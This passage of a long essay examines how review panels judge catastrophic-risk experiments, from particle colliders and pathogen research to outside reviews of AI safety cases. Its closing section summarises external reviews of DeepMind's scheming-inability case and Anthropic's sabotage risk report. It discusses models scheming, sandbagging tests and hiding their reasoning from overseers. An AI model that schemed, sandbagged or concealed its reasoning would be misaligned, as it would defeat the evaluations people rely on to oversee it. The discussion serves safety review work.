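| SCoPEx committee, from 2019 | No known stake | Outsiders to the project | Harvard | Relied on the research team |
| ARIA committee, 2025 | No known stake in the projects | Outsiders to the projects | ARIA, which funds the projects | The team's plans and an independent assessment |

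Only the Cambridge board had members whom neither the experimenters nor their funders had chosen. But its members knew so little about the subject that they needed months of help from people who understood it.

### The people who understand an experiment often want it done

In 2009 nearly 9,000 physicists were officially taking part in CERN's experiments, according to *The Black Hole Case*, and CERN said that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research. A judge would struggle to find an expert witness on collider safety with no stake in the outcome.

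The same problem affected the RHIC panel. Johnson cites the judge Richard Posner, who found that each of the four members either planned to take part in the collider's programme or wanted its results for his own theoretical work. In August 1999, while the review was still under way, its chair, Robert Jaffe, told MIT's student newspaper that someone had raised "an absurd safety question", which the laboratory's director could not ignore without damaging its reputation. Jaffe may have had good scientific reasons for thinking the question absurd, but a laboratory that wants a searching review should not choose a chair who thinks so.

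Scientists may also fear for their standing if they speak up. In 1957 the head of Brookhaven's physics department, Samuel Goudsmit, wrote that the laboratory must keep people off its main accelerator if their "emotional build-up might be detrimental to the cooperative spirit", however good they were at physics. That was four decades before RHIC, so it is weak evidence about Brookhaven in 1999. Still, large experiments need hundreds of people to cooperate, and a colleague who asks whether the machine could destroy the Earth can make cooperation harder.

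Johnson argues that physicists may take too much risk with the Earth even though they live on it too, because others would bear part of the cost. Economists call this moral hazard. Johnson illustrates it with a story from the memoirs of Mike Mullane, a space shuttle astronaut. Mullane had a seat on the windowless lower deck, where his job in an emergency was to open the escape hatch. During re-entry he stayed upstairs to watch the glowing gas outside, until the growing force pinned him to the floor. He alone made that choice, but it put the whole crew in extra danger, including him.

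The story shows that people who share a risk can still judge it badly. Even so, a physicist who thought a collider had a real chance of killing everyone would surely want to stop it. Moral hazard matters more when the chance seems too small to justify a delay, as it did to the RHIC panel.

Johnson also recalls how often great physicists wrongly dismissed nuclear dangers. In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that a uranium nucleus might split, and Enrico Fermi rejected the idea. Oppenheimer thought theory ruled out fission, and changed his mind only when a colleague showed him the signal on an oscilloscope. But neither man was defending an experiment against a safety complaint, so these mistakes look more like ordinary overconfidence, and reviewers with no stake could have made them too.

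### Outside experts, laypeople and legislatures

Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to join the debate about its risks well before anyone was ready to run it. The RHIC case supports him, because some of the most useful criticism of the safety reports came from outside the group that wrote them. Kent, one of these critics, worked in a mathematics department. Francesco Calogero, a physicist in Rome who had led the Pugwash disarmament conferences, raised detailed objections to both teams' analyses. The astronomer Martin Rees complained that the theorists seemed more interested in reassuring the public than in analysing the risk objectively.

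Being outside the panel was not enough to ensure a sound assessment, though. The Harvard physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson wrote in *Nature* that the strangelet worry was fair but that the two safety papers had settled it. Kent soon showed that the limits in those papers were far from reassuring. He was not completely independent, since CERN supported him financially while he wrote his critique. Even so, he criticized CERN's theorists by name, so a financial tie doesn't always determine a reviewer's conclusions. But Kent had chosen his own question, which members of an appointed panel usually cannot do.

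Experts from adjoining fields are well placed to check the statistics, look for hidden assumptions, and compare the risk with others that society accepts or rejects. They are less able to judge whether strange matter is stable, and the RHIC panel's final case depended on such theory. A panel therefore needs specialists as well as experts from adjoining fields.

Kent's point about timing may matter as much as his point about membership. Once a collider exists, stopping it wastes billions of dollars and disrupts many careers. Johnson thinks that even admitting the need for a delay could have ended a project like RHIC politically. If reviewers start work before construction, they can reject a project while much less money and fewer careers are at stake.

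Laypeople have no career in the field to protect, and they have as much right as any scientist to say how much risk is acceptable. But Johnson concedes that non-experts are usually thought to judge risk less rationally than experts. They rely on quick intuitions from personal experience, and nobody has experience of a catastrophe that has never happened. The Cambridge board made up for this with 75 hours of testimony. The two laypeople who joined NIH's 14 scientists could hardly have had the same influence.

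An academy of sciences, rather than the laboratory, could appoint the panel, but the academy's members come from the same profession as the experimenters. In the recombinant DNA case, the National Academy of Sciences let Berg pick his own committee.

A legislature has more distance from the scientists and can create a separate regulator. For example, Congress at first let the Atomic Energy Commission regulate itself, but in 1974 it split the commission and gave authority over commercial reactors to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The government's own nuclear laboratories, which later became part of the Department of Energy, went on regulating themselves. Johnson calls the results of self-regulation over the decades dismal. The department and its predecessors buried radioactive waste in cardboard boxes and injected people with plutonium without their knowledge.

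In 1999 a task force of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended that the commission take over regulation of the laboratories as well, to remove "the inherent conflict of interest arising from self-regulation". The commission would have gained authority, so it was not a neutral adviser either. The effort stalled. Johnson doubts that politicians will do much about such risks, because the harm would probably come after they leave office and the danger sounds like science fiction. The Cambridge city council did act, but it had a mayor who liked to talk about Frankenstein and a laboratory in its own city.

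### What a court could check

Johnson would give the job of review to judges, who do not depend on the laboratory for money, a career or their appointment. A lawsuit can also force an agency to hand over documents, which none of the panels in the table had the legal power to do.

American law makes it hard for judges to use this power against a federal experiment. Opponents have tried, or could try, three routes:

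- **A direct request to stop the experiment.** In 1999 Walter Wagner asked a court in San Francisco to halt RHIC because of the "risk of death". The government answered that nobody could sue it without its consent.
- **Environmental law.** An agency must describe the environmental effects of a major project, and a court checks whether it took a "hard look" at them. In 1997 opponents of the Cassini launch sued in Hawaii on this basis. The judge found that NASA had considered the risks carefully and said the court could not second-guess its expertise. Whether the launch was too dangerous did not matter.
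- **The Administrative Procedure Act.** This 1946 law lets courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". But it exempts decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion, and courts disagree about how far the exemption goes.

Johnson wants Congress, or the courts themselves, to allow a full review whenever an agency's own project might cause catastrophic and irreversible harm. He cites a 1946 case in which an appeals court stopped a coal company from removing the pillars that held up a mine beneath a railway. The court accepted that a disaster was unlikely but still considered the risk to the trains too great.

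Under his proposal, a judge would examine how the scientists had reached their view, without having to decide whether the physics was right. The judge would consider how new the theory was, how long the chain of argument was, how reliable the data were, and how well similar assurances had held up in the past, and would look for haste, self-interest, and pressure within the group. In the RHIC case, a judge with no training in physics could have seen problems with the review. The laboratory's director had picked the panel, its members had an interest in the results, they had finished in under three months, and they had called a one-in-10,000 limit comfortable.

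However, such signs are a reason to trust a safety report less, not evidence that the experiment is dangerous, and later data supported the RHIC panel's conclusion about strangelets. A judge who found such signs would do better to order a new review, by people the laboratory did not choose, than to ban the experiment. Johnson's proposal would also let anyone who alleges a catastrophic risk go to court, so judges would need a quick way to dismiss fanciful claims. And it would not cover CERN, which has immunity from legal process in both of its host countries.

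### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Nobody has tested different ways of appointing a panel on catastrophic risk, but economists have done so for pollution auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who were supposed to measure emissions in three seasons of the year.

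Factories could shop around for a friendly auditor, even under rules that looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common type in the study, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

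The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010 the researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
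- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at factories still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-check readings.

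Across all pollutants, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limits by 29 percentage points under the old system and by about 5 points under the new one. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories they had been assigned than at those that had hired them, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors. Factories responded to the new system by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

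Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they had not randomized its timing. They also warned that the results might not apply elsewhere and might fade if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### Would the same reforms work for expert panels?

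The Gujarat system depended on a second team that could measure the same chimney, usually within a couple of weeks, and compare the numbers. Nobody can check a panel's verdict on catastrophic risk this way. If an experiment goes well, a risk of one in a million looks the same afterwards as a risk of zero, so there is no sensible way to pay a panel for accuracy.

The auditors also had different motives from the collider physicists. Many auditors invented numbers to please a customer, whereas the physicists believed what they wrote. Paying reviewers from a central fund removes a reason to lie, but it does not make them less enthusiastic about the experiment.

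Random assignment also works best with a large pool of similar reviewers, such as the 42 auditing firms Gujarat had in the first year. Only a few people understand strangelets, and a random choice among people who mostly want the collider would still produce a panel that wants it. Random assignment would at least prevent the laboratory from picking the friendliest reviewers.

Separating the reviewers' appointment and payment from the reviewed party is easier to carry over. A laboratory could pay into a fund without choosing who receives the money, and the fee would be the same whether or not the panel approved the experiment. The fee would also have to be high enough to cover the work, since an underpaid reviewer has a reason to accept the laboratory's numbers without checking them.

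Some parts of a safety argument also allow back-checks. A second team could recount the cosmic-ray collisions or redo a calculation. Pathogen research allows more of these checks, because much of its risk depends on what people do in the laboratory. Inspectors could observe how often workers make mistakes or fail to report an exposure, and compare those rates with the ones in the safety assessment. Fouchier and his critics had very little data when they argued about such rates.

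### What happens when a panel says no

An accurate report is much more useful if someone has to act on it. In Gujarat, the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because they had the most to lose from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where it found pollution at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it found less than 1.5 times the limit.

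Most of the panels in the table could only give advice. If an advisory panel says no, the people in charge can overrule it, or ask again with different options, as happened to the US biosecurity board in 2012. The panel's main power is to embarrass them, which it can do only if its advice is public. ARIA's chief executive must publish a reply and explain any disagreement, which makes advice harder to ignore. It is also safer to include experts who have a stake on an advisory panel, because someone else makes the decision.

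A conditional verdict allows the experiment if the researchers first meet certain requirements. The Cambridge board accepted the research but demanded weaker organisms, and the SPICE panel asked for more work before the balloon could fly. Reviewers who find a fixable problem therefore do not have to choose between ignoring it and stopping the project. But someone has to check that the researchers keep to the conditions after the panel has finished its work, and Cambridge set up a permanent committee to do this.

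A panel with a binding verdict can stop an experiment. This makes choosing its members much more contentious, because whoever appoints them can control the outcome. The Cambridge city manager feared a fight over appointments even to a board that could only make recommendations.

Binding power also calls for stricter rules on conflicts of interest. American federal judges must withdraw from a case if they have a financial interest in it or personal knowledge of the disputed facts. Johnson uses this rule to argue that agencies should not referee their own experiments. But a collider panel that followed the rule strictly would lose many of the people who understand the machine. The remaining members would be generalists who depend on the experimenters for information. Cambridge avoided much of this difficulty by having the board hear the experts and give advice, which the elected council then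 turned into law.

Even a veto is useless if nobody asks the person who holds it. In 1942 Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field, knowing that the reaction might run out of control. Arthur Compton, who was in charge, decided not to tell the university's president, Robert Hutchins. Compton later explained that Hutchins, thinking of the university's welfare, could only have said no, and that "this answer would have been wrong."

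Compton was right that the reactor would run safely, but he kept the decision from Hutchins because Hutchins might have stopped him. A binding panel therefore needs a rule that experimenters must submit their plans, and a way to find plans they don't submit. The American pathogen policy of 2026 is meant to catch such plans by letting its review body audit projects that researchers have declared harmless.

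## What do adversarial review and publication add?

Reviewers with no stake in an experiment can still miss a flaw in the case for its safety. People tend to look for evidence that fits what they already believe and to accept it too easily (confirmation bias). A panel that expects an experiment to be safe will probably spend longer on the evidence for safety than on the evidence against it. Adversarial review assigns someone to argue against the safety case, and publication lets anyone else do so.

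| Form of challenge | How it works | Why it might counter confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | The panel tells one of its own members to argue against the likely verdict | Somebody has to raise objections even if everyone agrees |
| Red team | A separate group tries to show that the safety argument fails | The group succeeds by finding flaws, so it looks for them |
| Opposing experts | Specialists from each side argue before neutral judges | Each side looks for evidence that the other left out |
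| Open criticism | Anyone can attack the argument once it is public | Some readers won't share the panel's assumptions |

None of the collider panels faced a red team. Calogero (2001), in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, wanted a blue team to assess the risk of such an experiment as objectively as it could and a red team to use sound science to try to prove it dangerous. The blue team could then answer that the red team had needed too many far-fetched assumptions, and decision-makers would see both analyses. Calogero also hoped that a second team would reduce the chance that everybody overlooked a scenario. He understood that nuclear power plants already go through a similar review, with the builder's experts on one side and the licensing authority's on the other.

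A red team can always describe a disaster if it can assume anything, so its report alone would be a poor guide to the risk. The blue team's reply forces both sides to state which assumptions the disaster depends on.

### Does organized dissent improve decisions?

In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk pooled the results of earlier experiments in a meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that earlier research also supported dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two plans based on opposite assumptions. Both techniques did better than relying on unchallenged expert advice. But they also give a discussion more structure, which may account for some of the benefit.

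The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that a person playing a role could replace someone who really disagreed. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants had to decide on compensation in a legal case. Each participant thought she was exchanging views with other people, but the experimenters had written the others' arguments in advance. On the first ballot, she learned that two of the others also preferred a low payment. In some groups a third person, B, agreed as well. In other groups B argued for a high payment, either apparently sincerely or at the experimenter's request, as devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference between them had to come from whether the participant thought B was sincere.

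Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mainly prompted them to find more support for the view they already held. In a follow-up experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of solutions people proposed to a problem. They compared a sincere dissenter with a devil's advocate who was known to believe the assigned position, one who was known to reject it, and one whose real opinion was unknown. The sincere dissenter was more effective than all three, so even an advocate who believed the position had less effect when others knew the role was assigned.

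In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Another explanation, from Business Standard's *Book Extract*, is that devil's advocates have little to gain from winning and have done their job even if the group refutes them. This lack of incentive can't explain Nemeth's first result, because her sincere and assigned dissenters used the same words. But it could make the problem worse on a real panel, where a half-hearted advocate may also choose weaker arguments.

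### When a wrong dissenter helps

Nemeth's experiments measured the ideas people came up with, not whether groups reached the right answer. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested group accuracy in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. They asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. In most groups, each member received only part of the information, and the members could identify the best candidate only by combining what they knew.

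| Members' views before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and somebody preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 100% |

Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, while groups that agreed from the start talked for 15. The groups that disagreed also brought up more of the available information, 71 percent compared with 54 percent. One group that agreed stopped without exchanging any information once its members found that they all preferred the same candidate. A single dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split.

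The rise from 7 to 26 percent is the most useful result for review panels, since it suggests that a dissenter can help even when wrong. It is also the least certain, because it was barely statistically significant. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups with built-in disagreement did no better than the rest (12 percent of them chose correctly, against 24 percent of the others). Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that the 1985 method of creating disagreement had not worked well.

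*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) compared real and assigned dissent using 201 managers and employees in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the outset and others disagreed, and some of each used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preference, partly because it made them less confident.

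All these tasks were much simpler than judging a collider, and the job-candidate task had a known correct answer, which a panel on catastrophic risk never gets. Still, the results favour including someone who really doubts that the experiment is safe, and appointing a devil's advocate only if no competent doubter will serve. The 1999 RHIC panel had neither. A red team falls between a real doubter and a devil's advocate. Its members play a role, but they gain from finding flaws, especially if their pay or reputation depends on it. None of these studies tested a red team.

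### Why nobody built the science court

The most ambitious plan for having experts argue opposing sides came from the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz. He distrusted scientific advisory committees because their members often had fixed ideas and did not answer to the public (Jurs 2010, *Science Court*). In 1967 he proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment", which journalists later called the science court. It would separate scientific questions from political and moral ones, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the result.

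President Ford's administration set up a task force, which published a detailed version in 1976:

1. Advocates for each side list the facts that they consider relevant, and mark which of the other side's facts they accept.
2. They argue about the disputed facts before a panel of scientists, and cross-examine each other. Kantrowitz wanted judges from neighbouring fields, who would understand the evidence without having taken sides.
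3. The court publishes the agreed facts, its findings on the disputed ones, and a list of questions that nobody can yet answer.

The court would not recommend a policy. It might say how many cancers a given dose of radiation would cause, but not how many were acceptable.

About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, that September. Both presidential candidates endorsed the general idea, and the leaders of major scientific societies had done the same by January 1977. Then Jimmy Carter took office with other priorities, and the full trial never took place. Minnesota's governor suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the two sides never agreed to take part. Kantrowitz claimed some smaller successes. He said, for example, that the threat of a science court had brought experts together over routine breast X-rays for women under 50,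 after which professional societies changed their advice.

The plan had many critics from the start. The physicist Barry Casper objected that choosing which facts matter is already a political decision. Others doubted that anyone could understand a dispute well enough to judge it without already having an opinion, or feared that the court's findings would silence scientists who disagreed. A more modest proposal, in an article on the Cato Institute's website, was to let experts instead of lawyers cross-examine other experts at regulatory hearings.

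### What the small trials found

Allan Mazur, a member of the task force, later helped test parts of the procedure at Syracuse University. *The Science Court* (Mazur 1993) describes a dispute in New York State over whether the electromagnetic fields around power lines harmed people. The leading scientists on the two sides had testified at the same hearings for three years but had never discussed their disagreement with each other. Mazur asked the two scientists who feared a hazard to list their factual claims. Their opponents replied that the claims were vague and untestable, so the pair rewrote them. The opponents found the new list much better, and Mazur ended the exchange there because the two sides had isolated what they disagreed about.

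From this trial and a few that Kantrowitz ran at Berkeley and Dartmouth, Mazur concluded that separating facts from policy was easy in practice, and that opposing experts disagreed on fewer points than they thought. The remaining disputes always concerned questions that nobody had the data to answer. He therefore decided that the judges were unnecessary, and that a referee could instead help the two sides write down where they agreed and disagreed.

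For speculative catastrophes, that list would be valuable but not enough, because most questions in this field lack data and somebody still has to decide whether the experiment goes ahead. In their published exchange, Fouchier and his critics traced most of their disagreement to two of his assumptions, producing something close to Mazur's list without a court.

Mazur found that in every trial, the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part and the winning side had to be talked into it. This is probably the best explanation for why so few people used the procedure. A laboratory with a finished machine and permission to start is on the winning side and has little to gain from a public hearing, so a review that needs its consent will rarely take place.

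### What outsiders can check

If a panel publishes its verdict without the argument, the public has to take the verdict on trust. Once the argument is public, outsiders can redo the calculations, look for hidden assumptions and check whether the conclusion follows. Kent did this, and his criticism led the RHIC panel to withdraw its claim of a comfortable margin. Outsiders can also keep checking for years, which is how Tegmark and Bostrom found the flaw in the panel's argument from the Earth's survival.

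Calogero caught a mistake of this kind in the wider collider debate. Physicists had theoretical reasons to think a disaster unlikely, and evidence from cosmic rays gave a separate upper limit on its probability. An eminent colleague wanted to multiply the figures to get a much smaller one. Calogero answered with the example of a box that holds one black ball and one white ball. Theory gives a probability of 1/2 for drawing the black one, and a long record of draws also gives about 1/2, but nobody would conclude that the probability is 1/4. Two estimates of the same probability can make people more confident in it, but they don't make it smaller.

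Publication in a journal doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked a paper this carefully. By Calogero's account, Dar and colleagues submitted their paper on exploding stars to *Physics Letters B* on 2 November 1999, and the editor accepted it the next day. Closer scrutiny came from a few volunteers, who had little time. The RHIC panel posted its revised report in May 2000, and the collider started that summer. Critics of the Gryphon study had less than a month to review a thousand pages. Calogero wondered how much had been spent on estimating the risks compared with building the experiments, and wrote that he would be disturbed if it was less than a few percent. A laboratory that wants useful criticism could pay critics and leave enough time to act on what they find before the experiment starts.

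### When a panel writes to reassure

Scientific papers normally avoid absolute statements, but Calogero thought nothing less would calm people who feared the end of the world. A panel that knows newspapers will quote it is therefore tempted to sound more certain than it is. Calogero was not seriously worried about the colliders and thought the experts had acted in good faith, but he found their reports "occasionally tainted by an excessive awareness of the public relations relevance of the exercise". Many of the physicists he spoke to seemed to care more about how a statement would sound than whether it was complete. Some wanted the public to leave collider safety to physicists but insisted that biologists needed outside oversight.

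Most of this comes from private conversations that nobody else can check. The phrases the RHIC panel later deleted are better evidence, because anyone can compare the two versions.

Calogero gave two reasons for scientists to be candid even when an alarmed public might block good research. Scientists who mute their disagreements are more likely to make a silly mistake, and if the public notices, it will justifiably stop trusting them. He accepted that press officers might play down dangers to some extent, as long as the scientists did not. That distinction is hard to defend, because far more people read the press release than the report, and Brookhaven's 1999 statement quoted the panel's chair.

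### What publication costs

A published argument about collider safety is no use to a terrorist, since a collider costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Publishing a method for changing a virus is more dangerous, as the government's advisers feared in the bird flu dispute, because many more laboratories could repeat it. Publishing a dangerous method matters partly because it lets more people take the risk, and their risks add up. Calogero would have accepted a collider with a risk of global catastrophe below one in a trillion per year. If a billion people each ran a risk of that size, the total would be about one in a thousand per year.

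However, checking a safety argument often requires different information from repeating an experiment. Fouchier and his critics argued in print about infection rates, vaccination and quarantine without needing to list the mutations that made the virus spread. Review and secrecy are harder to reconcile when the dangerous details are themselves the evidence, for instance when reviewers have to judge how harmful a new strain would be.

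Companies also want to protect commercial secrets. This is a weaker reason to withhold information, because disclosure would hurt the company and not the public. But a company that fears losing its secrets may refuse to let reviewers in.

Reviewers may also soften what they write. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, acknowledges this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks of AI systems that four developers were using internally. METR says that its work depends on good relations with such companies, and that this affected its decisions. It let companies withdraw from the project silently, avoided inviting comparisons between them, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is ordinary editorial caution.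 Letting companies withdraw silently is more troubling, because readers can't know whether another company took part and then left.

Calogero's account of a French committee shows why reviewers might be careful. President Mitterrand created the committee to study major risks, and it could choose its own subjects and publish without the government's permission. It studied the danger of running a high-speed railway line close to a nuclear power station. Soon afterwards, a single line in a budget bill abolished the committee without explanation. Calogero could only guess that the railway study was the reason.

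### Publishing part of the argument

The simplest compromise between full publication and secrecy is a redacted report that marks every deletion where it occurs. Readers then know which steps they cannot check and that the rest is complete. They still cannot tell whether a deletion hides a harmless detail or a flaw in the argument, so someone they trust has to read the full text and tell them.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how this can work. The AI developer Anthropic gave METR both versions of a risk report and asked it to comment publicly on the deletions. METR considered four things:

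- **Scope:** what kind of material the company had removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether the company's stated reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercial information, really applied.
- **Balance:** whether those reasons outweighed the public's interest in knowing.
- **Materiality:** whether any deletion affected a point on which METR disagreed with the report.

METR found the deletions small and reasonable. It also asked Anthropic to summarize some of the deleted material, because METR's conclusions depended on it, and Anthropic added a short description. A summary like this is often the best compromise, since readers learn what kind of evidence exists without seeing it.

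METR (2026) followed the same practice with a later Anthropic report, and in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) it tried to mark each place where a conclusion relies on evidence the public cannot see. For the report on four developers, METR gave only one general statement that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. But METR alone judged what was important, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

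The value of a reviewer's endorsement depends on how free the reviewer is from the developer's control. In 2025, Anthropic could check METR's review for confidential information before publication. Anthropic changed nothing, and METR says the check did not affect its conclusions or tone. For the 2026 report on the four developers, the companies could no longer approve the text, but each still decided which of its own confidential information METR could publish.

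When even a summary would be dangerous, a panel can give the full text to a limited group of vetted readers, as the American biosecurity board first wanted for the bird flu papers. This allows more criticism than secrecy does, but whoever chooses the readers can leave out the people most likely to object.

A panel can also publish its members' dissents, usually without revealing secrets. Outsiders knew from the biosecurity board's 12-to-6 vote that a third of the members had objected, but they learned Michael Osterholm's reasons only because his letter leaked. At Asilomar, the virus group issued a stricter statement within a day of Andrew Lewis's minority report.

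## What happened when outsiders reviewed AI safety cases?

AI developers have begun to publish safety cases for their own models, and since late 2025 a few outsiders have checked some of these arguments step by step. The reviewers mostly agreed that the models posed little risk of catastrophe but often found the arguments for that conclusion weak.

### The parts of a safety case

Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, is short enough to show how a safety case works. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it serves. As Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe it, the argument has three steps:

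1. To do severe harm by scheming, a model needs two abilities. One is stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans. The other is at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and what situation it is in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot do severe harm by scheming.

Step 3 is the claim, and steps 1 and 2 are the argument for it. The claim follows logically from those two steps, so anyone who doubts it has to doubt one of them. Both steps need evidence. DeepMind supported step 1 with published research and its own analysis of how a model might cause harm. It supported step 2 with tests in which the model attempted tasks meant to stand in for real scheming.

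A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine a step if it proved right. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and its low score would then not show that it lacked the ability. Sandbagging could affect the tests of both abilities at once, so testing two gives DeepMind little protection against it. A different defeater applies to step 1, which would fail if someone found a way to do severe harm without much stealth. The developer has to answer each defeater or explain why it accepts the remaining doubt.

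DeepMind only had to show that the model couldn't do much harm if its aims were bad. This is a big advantage of its argument, because nobody knows how to prove that a model's aims are good.

### Six outsiders read DeepMind's paper

The review by Barrett and colleagues took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft. Otherwise the team worked from published documents.

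The six reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, much as Calogero's red team would have done for a collider. Each first read the paper alone and listed concerns, so the group would not settle on one person's view too early.

The reviewers found that DeepMind's paper never defined "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had described it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and said that society should decide what counts. The reviewers had to choose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind has a point that a company should not decide alone how much harm is acceptable, but it can still state which harms its argument covers. Unless it does, nobody can say what would prove the argument wrong.

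The setting was also unclear. DeepMind wrote that the argument applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Gmail. DeepMind did not specify whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory that people might connect to it, either. A model that can only answer a researcher's questions is much less dangerous than one that can change software on billions of phones, so a reviewer needs to know which one the safety case covers.

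### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and that a scheming model under similar oversight would therefore have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do so. The only support Barrett and colleagues found for this was a short paragraph saying that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. They cited two accidents in response.

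On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The crashes cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got past the ordinary checks without any need for stealth.

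The Knight Capital loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, which weakens that example. Both cases were also accidents. A saboteur, unlike someone who makes a mistake, has to avoid suspicion, so neither case proves that a saboteur of ordinary skill would succeed. Still, the CrowdStrike case is hard to reconcile with the assumption that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. DeepMind could repair this step of its argument by limiting it to settings where no single change can do so much damage, but it would then have to describe those settings.

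The test results also did not support step 2 as strongly as DeepMind needed. Barrett and colleagues thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. The tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range, the stealth tests overlapped, and DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging.

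DeepMind also should not rely on the argument indefinitely. The argument assumes that models lack certain abilities, and developers are trying to build some of those abilities because a model that understands its situation better is a more useful product. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to say what observations would make it stop relying on the argument.

Overall, the reviewers found "important gaps and shortcomings", which they thought were typical of the field. They praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning explicitly and publishing its tests. They did not conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro could do severe harm.

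Some of the reviewers' criticism is harsher than it needed to be. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. They also marked it down for breaking the rules of a particular safety case format, and one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had co-written the guidance for that format. But the undefined harm, the unclear setting and the CrowdStrike example are separate issues that would matter in any format.

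More contact with DeepMind would have saved the reviewers a lot of work. They spent much of their time reconstructing things DeepMind may already have had, such as a description of the system and a list of ways it could fail. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing material.

### METR's first two reviews

METR has had much more contact with Anthropic, the developer it reviews most often. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

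The first report covered two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, presented it as practice for obligations that the company might later have under its own safety policy. They looked at nine ways a model could help bring about a later catastrophe, for instance by deliberately doing poor safety research. They concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Three general claims supported this:

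- Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially ones that took more than tens of minutes.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks while doing complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR agreed with the first claim, mostly agreed with the other two, and accepted the conclusion. Its main objection was that the second claim covered only complex tasks. A model might not need to write out simple reasoning, such as noticing that it is being tested, so not finding such reasoning in its written thoughts would be weak evidence that it hadn't occurred.

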